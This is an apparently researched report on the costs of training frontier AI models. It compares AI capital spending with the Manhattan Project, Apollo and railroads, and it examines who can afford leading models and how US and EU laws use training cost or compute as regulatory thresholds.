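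*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' latest capital expenditure plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

| Quantity | Amount | Share of US GDP | Compared with the 0.4% peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of Grok 4, 2025 (amortized, Epoch AI) | $490 million | 0.0016% | 1/250 |
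| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2025 (rented, Epoch AI) | $8 billion | 0.026% | 1/15 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2026, if it takes half of the planned $50 billion | $25 billion | 0.08% | 1/5 |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% | 3 times |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2026 plans | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | More than 5 times |

Grok 4's training run also cost far less in total than any of the three projects. The LHC cost as much to build as 17 such runs, and the Manhattan Project cost as much as 67. At their planned rate for 2026, the four companies spend as much every two to three weeks as the entire Manhattan Project cost.

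None of the three quantities exactly matches a megaproject. The cost of a final training run is too narrow, because the Manhattan Project's total includes its factories, laboratories and administration. One company's R&D compute is closer in scope but omits staff. Capital expenditure is too broad, because it also pays for cloud services and running models, and some of it has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital expenditure.

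The companies also spend part of the money abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only equipment and buildings in the United States, and only the computer spending that exceeded its earlier trend. By this narrower measure, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The four companies' worldwide capital expenditure in the same quarter, calculated from Fitzgerald's totals, was about 1.7 percent of GDP at an annual rate. Even 1.4 percent is more than three times the peak share of GDP spent on Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

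### What a $100 billion run would represent

Some forecasts predict a final training run costing $100 billion, which would equal 0.31 percent of 2026 US GDP. That is about three quarters of the 0.4 percent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took in their peak years, and a run would have to cost $130 billion to match them. The $100 billion run would cost three times as much as the whole Manhattan Project and between a third and two thirds as much as the whole of Apollo, depending on the estimate used for Apollo. The run would be over in months, whereas Apollo's spending lasted fourteen years.

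These figures treat $100 billion as the amortized cost of the run. The hardware would cost far more. Deutsche Bank estimated that a run of about this size would need $900 billion of equipment, or 2.8 percent of a year's GDP. A company that bought the equipment over three years would spend 0.9 percent of GDP a year, more than twice the peak of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Whether a training run would be "smaller than Apollo" therefore depends on whether somebody already owns the chips.

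Epoch AI found that if the US government pooled the country's AI chips in a national project, it could complete a training run by the end of 2027 as large as the existing trend would reach only around 2030. The annual cost, as a share of GDP, would be less than NASA's budget during Apollo. NASA's whole budget in 1966 was one and a half times what it spent on Apollo, so that ceiling is about 0.6 percent of GDP, or just under $200 billion in 2026. The four companies already plan to spend almost four times that amount. A national project would add a single owner who could use all the chips to train one model.

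### Where the analogy breaks down

The government paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo and was the only customer for the results. Neither project had to earn a financial return. The Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times its original estimate of $148 million, and in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

Technology companies answer to shareholders, who can sell their stock. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all just reported negative free cash flow for the quarter. Microsoft still had a surplus, but its planned capital expenditure for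 2026 equals 93 percent of the $183 billion in operating cash it generated in its latest fiscal year. Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash measures the strain on a company better than its share of GDP does.

Apollo earned no revenue, so taxpayers paid its full cost. OpenAI and Anthropic are earning revenue while they expand, and Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026. Gross spending on AI therefore overstates how much money investors have to supply, at least while customers keep paying.

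AI hardware can also serve many purposes, but the Manhattan Project likewise paid for plants that remained useful after the first bombs. About 84 percent of its money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the nuclear material, and they could go on producing after the war. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 percent. Brookings calculates that the first four atomic bombs cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but it divides nearly all the project's spending among them, which is like charging a whole cluster to the first few models trained on it. Apollo fits the analogy worst, since two thirds of its cost went into developing and building rockets and spacecraft, most of which flew only once.

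The LHC resembles a training cluster more than the other two do. Several groups of scientists share it, and CERN expected it to run for about 20 years. Running it cost about 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012, so at that rate, six years of operation would cost as much as construction. But its physicists publish their results, while AI developers keep most of theirs secret.

AI companies compete, so they duplicate one another's work without sharing what they learn, and the industry pays several times for similar models. Total spending on training therefore overstates the cost of producing one model of a given quality. The Manhattan Project also funded several methods at once, three for enriching uranium and another for producing plutonium, because nobody knew in advance which would work. These plants took about three quarters of its budget, but a single manager could compare the results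 and shift money to the best method. Competition also makes AI spending harder to stop than spending on a public program. Apollo ended when the government no longer wanted to fund it, but if one AI company withdrew, its rivals would probably take over its customers and some of its chips.

### Railroads and telecoms

Private investment booms are closer parallels because many companies built at once, earned money while building and competed for the same customers. The historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI with American railroads in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). Railroad construction averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at nearly 5 percent. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky put the railroad peak at 6 percent and the telecom peak at 1 percent. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm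 Apollo Global Management, gives figures for later booms in *The AI Capex Boom* (2026).

| Investment | Share of US GDP | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, average for the 1870s and 1880s | 2.5% | Ahamed |
| Railroads, peak | 5–6% | Ahamed; Kedrosky |
| Telecom networks, peak in 2000 | 1–1.2% | Kedrosky; Slok |
| All information technology, peak around 2000 | Nearly 5% | Ahamed |
| Housing, peak in 2005 | 6.6% | Slok |
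| Large cloud companies, expected for 2027–2029 | About 3% a year | Slok |

Whether AI has overtaken the internet boom depends on how broadly that boom is defined. The four companies had passed the telecom peak by 2025. But businesses in the 1990s were also buying computers and software, and Advisor Perspectives argued in October 2025 that total technology investment had risen much more then than AI had raised it so far. By Ahamed's figures, the 1990s increase was nearly 2 percentage points of GDP. The rise in AI infrastructure spending has since come close to that. In Slok's data, data center investment was 0.6 percent of GDP in 2023, and the plans for 2026 imply a rise of about 1.6 points in three years. If it reaches the 3.1 percent analysts expect for 2027, the rise since 2023 will be 2.5 points.

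Slok thinks the speed at which investment changes matters more for the economy than its level. He expects data center investment to grow by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing in its fastest years and 0.15 for telecoms. Investment could fall just as quickly. Housing investment fell from 6.2 to 3.0 percent of GDP between early 2006 and the end of 2008, and a severe recession followed. The smaller telecom collapse led to a mild recession.

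Ahamed worries most about how companies finance the boom. Railroads raised more than three quarters of their construction money by selling bonds, often for lines that duplicated others or crossed thinly populated country. After the banker Jay Cooke's firm failed in September 1873, a third of all American railroad bonds stopped paying interest within two years. The big technology companies began in a much stronger position because they could pay for data centers out of profits, but Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Still, Anthropic's expensive short-term compute contracts suggest that demand is stronger than it was on many of the failed railroad lines.

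The parallel is weakest on how long the assets last. Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that AI data centers need "frequent hardware replacement", unlike railroads, which can last a century. According to its accounts, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, which have lives of 7 to 40 years. If the same split applies to all four companies, about $480 billion of their 2026 spending will buy equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete by the early 2030s. The other $260 billion or so, spent on longer-lived assets, is 0.8 percent of GDP, a third of the share that the United States put into railroads in an average year of the 1870s and 1880s.

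Railroad investors who lost their money in 1873 left behind track that later owners could use for decades. After a similar crash in AI, the buildings and grid connections would keep much of their usefulness, but a buyer could use the chips for only a few years.

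## BLOOM, Inflection and Z.ai: who can still afford to train a leading model

In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a large open language model, on a French public supercomputer for about $3 million, including experiments. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent that much on computing every 40 minutes. Public institutions can still train models, and companies with a small fraction of Anthropic's budget train very good ones, but far fewer organizations can pay for the research needed to advance the frontier.

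### BLOOM on a public supercomputer

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, brought together more than 1,200 researchers from 38 countries, according to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022). It trained the model on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French agency GENCI. The model's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips.

BigScience was unsure what BLOOM had cost. The model's web page first gave $7 million to $15 million. A contributor called teven later lowered the estimate to between $2 million and $5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments, in an edit titled *Training cost estimate*. None of these figures include the researchers' time. If each of the 1,200 researchers had given only two weeks, at a hypothetical salary of $100,000 a year, their work would have cost $4.6 million, probably more than the computing.

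OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about a month after BLOOM's run ended. GPT-4 took about 50 times as many chip-hours on the same kind of chip and cost 39 times as much at cloud prices ($78 million against $2 million). GPT-4's run would have taken 17 years on BLOOM's 384 chips. BLOOM was closer in cost to the models that outsiders knew about at the time, such as Google's PaLM, which was announced that April and cost about six times as much.

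Jean Zay has grown since then. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a new section with 1,456 H100s, which offers French scientists up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year. Lucie, which has a twenty-fifth of BLOOM's parameters, used 574,564 of those hours. DeepSeek-V3's final run would take a little over a fifth of a year's supply, if an H100 does at least as much work as DeepSeek's H800s. Grok 4's would take the entire supply for 19 years. A public laboratory could carry out the final run of a strong model that somebody else had already designed, if other scientists gave up their share of the machine.

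### Inflection's billion dollars

Inflection AI, an American startup founded in 2022, had far more money than BigScience. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, bringing its total funding to about $1.5 billion. That November it announced Inflection-2, which it said was trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half of GPT-4's compute. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

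Inflection must have been able to afford the final training run. With the 8-bit arithmetic Inflection said it had used, and at 35 percent utilization, the run would have taken 4 million chip-hours, or $8 million at $2 an hour. Even at twice that price, it would have cost about 1 percent of the money raised. But the company had also announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. At $60,000 per installed chip, the figure assumed earlier for a complete cluster, it would have cost $1.3 billion to buy, as much as the entire June funding round.

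Inflection planned to rent chips instead of buying them, which spreads the cost over time. Its main product was a free chatbot that brought in little revenue, so each new generation of models would have needed new investors. Its failure suggests that raising enough for one frontier-scale run is weak evidence that a company can keep training leading models. It doesn't prove that a startup with a billion dollars was bound to fail, since Anthropic was in a similar position in 2023 and survived.

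### Z.ai's smaller budget

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, publishes the weights of its GLM models for anyone to download. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, and lost 2.07 billion yuan, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). By August its annualized revenue was $1.6 billion, or about $133 million a month, nearly as much as its revenue for the whole first half.

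Z.ai's research and development expenses for the half-year, including staff, were 2.13 billion yuan (about $318 million). Anthropic spent 28 times that on computing alone in the same six months, though part of Anthropic's spending was for serving customers.

Z.ai gets impressive results for the money. In a controlled test, Epoch AI let Z.ai's open model GLM 5.3 attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model compromised six versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome.

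Z.ai improved GLM 5.3 mainly through post-training. According to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026), the company kept the previous version's design and size, expanded reinforcement learning, and says the share of coding tasks the model completes rose by more than half. The smaller GLM 5.3 Flash uses 18 billion parameters per token and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. That takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3, so pretraining would cost about $5 million at DeepSeek's efficiency and assumed price.

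Z.ai still depends on investors. In July 2026 it sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to fund six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI startup is about to hit $1bn in sales* cautions that much of its revenue comes from state-owned buyers. That may no longer be true, because sales of models installed on customers' own machines, which went to many government bodies and state banks, fell from 74 percent of revenue in 2025 to less than 14 percent in the first half of 2026.

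### How concentrated training has become

Companies have almost entirely replaced universities as the source of leading models. Stanford's AI Index put industry's share of notable new models at 60 percent for 2023, nearly 90 percent for 2024 and more than 90 percent for 2025. "Notable" includes widely cited research models as well as large ones, so industry's share of the largest models is probably higher.

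GPT-4 was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has since listed 33 such models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and several Chinese companies. But that much compute cost only about $20 million on rented H100s in November 2026, so the number of organizations above this threshold can rise every year even as the frontier becomes more exclusive. Based on public estimates through 2026, only xAI has clearly passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI probably has too, and it is unclear whether Google and Anthropic have.

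Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent. In *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, compared with about $800 billion for American data centers. Rhodium thinks a lack of money, as well as a shortage of chips, limits China's expansion. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

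The revenue gap is similar. The revenue figures in the table come from Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The other columns give Rhodium's estimates, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

| Developer | Annualized revenue, 2026 | Gross margin | Company value ÷ annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | – | 34 |
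| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | – | 50 |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 45% | 163 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | – |

The four Chinese startups raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, twenty times as much as in all of 2025. Investors value them much more highly relative to revenue than Anthropic, so a fall in share prices would hurt them sooner.

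### Why catching up is cheap

The best argument against worrying about these figures is that any given level of performance quickly becomes affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

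This is the price of using a model, and it does not directly measure the cost of training one. The estimate also depends on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye's method switches to the cheapest model as soon as it appears, which many customers do not do.

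In the earlier estimates from CNAS and Amodei, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about fourfold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the compute later models need to match an existing one falls by a factor of about 60 a year on average, or 16 at the median. The analysis leaves out many proprietary models whose training compute is not public. If one of those reached a capability level earlier and with less compute than the model the analysis counts as first, the true decline is slower.

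Followers also save on experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways they can do so: they read papers, hear rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. A follower that could skip every experiment would pay:

Follower's cost = cost of the leader's final runs ÷ (yearly fall in cost)^(years behind)

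OpenAI's final training runs for its 2024 models cost about $480 million. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold each year, a company one year behind could match them for $120 million. At the LessWrong median, a 16-fold yearly fall, it could do so for $30 million. OpenAI spent $5 billion in total on R&D compute that year, at least 40 times what the later company would spend.

Recent Chinese models fit this argument. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. This doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because general benchmarks and cyber capabilities are different, but a lag of months seems well supported. On this view, a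 few companies hold each new level of capability only temporarily, and the public gets most of the benefit soon after they reach it.

### What the followers depend on

The formula depends on someone else having already found out what works. If every developer waited a year to save money on experiments, there would be nothing new to copy. A company at the frontier has no finished model to copy, so it has to pay for the experiments that fail. Epoch AI estimates that training costs for frontier language models have grown 3.5 times a year, even as older capabilities have become cheaper.

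In practice, followers still run many experiments. Final runs took only about an eighth of Z.ai's R&D compute, a share close to OpenAI's. Applying Z.ai's ratio to the $120 million above brings the follower's bill to almost $1 billion. That is a fifth of what OpenAI spent, but few organizations have that much money, and it buys a model that is a year old.

The saving from distillation is harder to measure. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its models. The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. Its GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-generated text on the web. Leading developers can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models internal. It is unclear how much that would slow the followers, because nobody outside those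 companies knows how much of their progress comes from copied answers and how much from their own research.

Arriving late also lowers what a model can earn. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, by 66 percent a quarter. At that rate, a company two quarters late would face a price 88 percent below the original.

Publishing a model's weights further lowers what its developer earns from it. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026) reports that within a day of Z.ai releasing GLM 5.3 Flash on August 26, 2026, 12 other companies were selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

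Moonshot has tried to recover some of this money. Under the license for its Kimi K3 model, companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must negotiate a separate agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can hold copyright in model weights, so the license may be hard to enforce. Z.ai and its Chinese competitors have trained strong models cheaply, but they have not yet shown that they can pay for the next ones without new investors.

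### Public computing programs

Governments have responded by offering researchers shared computing. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, partly with computing donated by companies. The European Union wants to build "gigafactories", large data centers for training AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven, for about €30 billion.

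The table compares these sums with Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, which averaged $107 million a day. Jean Zay's chip-hours are priced at the November 2026 rate for an H100.

| Public program | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay's H100 section, one year | $38 million | 8 hours |
| US research resource as proposed in 2023, average year | $433 million | 4 days |
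| Europe's seven gigafactories, total | About $35 billion | 11 months |

The American task force proposed an average yearly budget of $433 million, equal to Anthropic's entire compute expense for 2023. Three years later, Anthropic was spending that much in less than a week.

Europe's €30 billion plan is on a different scale, but comparing it directly with Anthropic's annual bill makes it look larger than it is. The €30 billion would buy buildings and chips for several years of use, while Anthropic's bill is mostly rent for the current year. Spread over five years, the plan comes to about $7 billion a year, less than a fifth of Anthropic's annual rate. Private investors are also expected to supply much of the money, and they will want paying customers. At Bernstein's price per gigawatt, the whole sum would buy about one gigawatt, divided among seven sites. Anthropic's first deal for Google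 TPUs alone covers slightly more than that.

A public program can be useful without matching the leading companies. A tenth of one gigafactory would be enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run many times, and scientists need far less computing power to study models that others have trained. But none of these programs would let a public institution carry out a frontier developer's research and check its results independently.

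### Coordination and oversight

Cottier and colleagues think having so few developers at the frontier could make it easier for those developers to coordinate on responsible development. They also think it leaves a powerful technology with little public oversight, and with less influence from universities and the rest of society.

Four companies can agree on a safety test or a delay more easily than forty, and a regulator has fewer companies to inspect. But the followers limit what such an agreement can achieve. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show that some dangerous capabilities reach freely downloadable models, which no developer can withdraw once people have copied them. An agreement would have to include China to outlast the American companies' lead. The United States and China have together received about 82 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022.

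The oversight problem gets worse as research budgets grow, because outsiders cannot repeat the experiments behind a company's claims and can examine its best models only on its terms. Open-weight models help somewhat, since a group like Epoch AI could test GLM 5.3 for a few thousand dollars without Z.ai's permission. But GLM 5.3 trails the frontier, and by the time outsiders test it, the leading companies may have been using something more capable for months.

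## California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act: training cost as a legal threshold

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Both AI safety bills set a threshold of $100 million in training cost. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and in March 2026 New York amended the RAISE Act to base the threshold on the developer's revenue instead. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 again uses spending, but it counts a company's total spending on AI development over three years rather than the cost of one model.

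### SB 1047's two-part test

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol, guard against theft and be able to shut a model down, all before training began. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied these duties to any model that met both of two conditions:

- Training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- That computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training started.

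Fine-tuning an existing covered model would have created a new one if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill therefore used the cloud-price cost, even for companies that own their chips. This matters most for Google, whose Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $30 million on an amortized basis but $191 million at cloud prices. The developer would have chosen the price and calculated the cost itself, and its assessment only had to be reasonable. Rented runs would have had one outside check, since operators of very large clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

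A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization costs $100 million if each chip-hour costs $1.44. H100s rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, so an ordinary 16-bit run that exceeded the compute threshold would also have exceeded the dollar threshold. Only unusually efficient runs, such as those in 8-bit arithmetic, could have exceeded the compute threshold for less than $100 million. The gap between the two thresholds was wider for fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $42 million, about four times the bill's $10 million threshold.

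An earlier version of SB 1047, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, had no dollar condition. It also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. As algorithms improved, that clause would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, including those of startups. In June 2024 legislators removed it and added the $100 million condition. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this severely weakened the bill. Supporters used the new figure to reassure small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or nothing new to do.

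### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to selecting models by cost and size. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

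The bill would have had to cover more models to meet the first objection and fewer uses to meet the second. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about capabilities and actual risks, but he did not propose a test a developer could apply before training.

The bill's defenders mainly answered the first objection. California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* argues that no bill can anticipate every future risk, so the legislature should have passed this one and widened it later. It quotes an open letter in which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with current and former employees of leading AI companies, said that testing the most powerful models for severe harms was feasible. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argues that the real choice was whether to require safe development of the most capable models or let companies develop them unsafely and impose restrictions afterward.

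The clause that legislators deleted in June would have covered some of the smaller models that worried Newsom. His objection is stronger now than in 2024, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the companies that train such models are still among the richest in the field. This supports regulating by developer more than regulating by use, which Newsom preferred.

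### How New York dropped its dollar figure

New York's bill began with a lower limit. In its first version, a company became a "large developer" if it had trained a frontier model with more than $5 million of computing and had spent over $100 million in total. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in either of two ways:

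- Training took more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million.
- The developer made it by distillation from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The RAISE Act defined "compute cost" as the cost of computing for the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. *RTFB the RAISE Act* called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was more precise than California's, which mentioned neither published prices nor a final run. Large customers often pay less than published prices, so using those prices would have made models look more expensive and brought slightly more of them under the law.

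The $5 million rule applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A startup that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have had no duties under it. The rule mattered for companies such as OpenAI that release small versions of their own large models, though some of those versions would have fallen below the $5 million threshold. GPT-4o mini, for example, cost an estimated $4 million to train.

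Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. By then, legislative leaders had promised to replace its cost thresholds with a revenue requirement of $500 million (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so on a literal reading the cost thresholds were in force for about a week.

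The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) defines a frontier model by compute alone, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and drops the rule on distilled models. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer later applies to the model. If a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and then releases three updates, each trained with another 1.5 × 10²⁵, the third update crosses the threshold.

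From January 1, 2027, every developer of such a model will have to publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Companies that only use or host other companies' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

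### SB 53, the EU AI Act and the federal bills

New York copied its new thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, from SB 53, the law California passed in September 2025 after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* reports that the legislature raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier draft to answer opponents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

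The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no dollar test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about $20 million of H100 time at November 2026 prices. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, though it can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

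A lower threshold covers more models whose training compute outsiders can't determine. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and has identified another 22 that it believes are below that level but can't confidently rule out.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would cover models above 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on companies that spend a lot on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit.

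Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by the powers they would give the government rather than by their thresholds. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let an agency limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development. Such a limit could apply directly to training compute, so the government could restrict compute as well as use it to decide who is covered.

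| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, or distilled for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the stricter duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
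| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as the amended RAISE Act | In force |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, for "large" developers | Since revised, not passed |

### Four models and a $100 million threshold

The next table shows whether three real models and one hypothetical run exceed a $100 million threshold under each of the four definitions of cost. The hypothetical run uses just under 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at $2 an hour and lasts 100 days.

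| Measure | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.5 | Run just under 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | No ($40 million) | No ($1.5–2.8 million) | Probably ($200–310 million) | Unclear ($70–115 million) |
| Cloud-price cost | No ($78 million) | No ($5.6 million) | Probably ($400 million) | Yes ($139 million) |
| Acquisition cost | Yes ($800 million) | No ($41–84 million) | Yes ($3.8 billion) | Yes ($1.7 billion) |
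| Development cost | Yes ($140–190 million) | Probably not ($20–70 million) | Yes ($1–2 billion) | Yes (at least $150 million) |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP? | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Covered by SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act? | No | No | Unclear | No |

The amortized costs in the last two columns are rough estimates. The low estimates are half the cloud price, which is the usual ratio, and the high estimates use the cost per chip-hour of the hypothetical cluster described at the start. Acquisition costs in those columns assume $60,000 per installed chip.

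Whether GPT-4 would meet a $100 million threshold depends on how the law defines training cost. Altman said the model cost more than $100 million, but its final training run would have cost less than that at cloud prices. A threshold based on his remark would therefore have exempted GPT-4 if the law counted only the final run.

GPT-4.5 probably meets every cost threshold, but its training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's test scores, which is below the legal compute threshold. The chip count and training time behind the $400 million estimate imply about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, well above the threshold. OpenAI knows the actual figure, but an outsider could not have checked a claim that the model was exempt.

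The hypothetical run would be exempt despite costing $139 million, because both bills covered only models that exceeded both the cost and compute thresholds. A developer counts operations during training, so it can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the compute threshold.

### The case for counting dollars

Supporters of dollar thresholds can point out that legislators and startup founders understand $100 million, while few people have any sense of 10²⁶ operations. A founder whose company has raised $20 million can see at once that the law does not apply.

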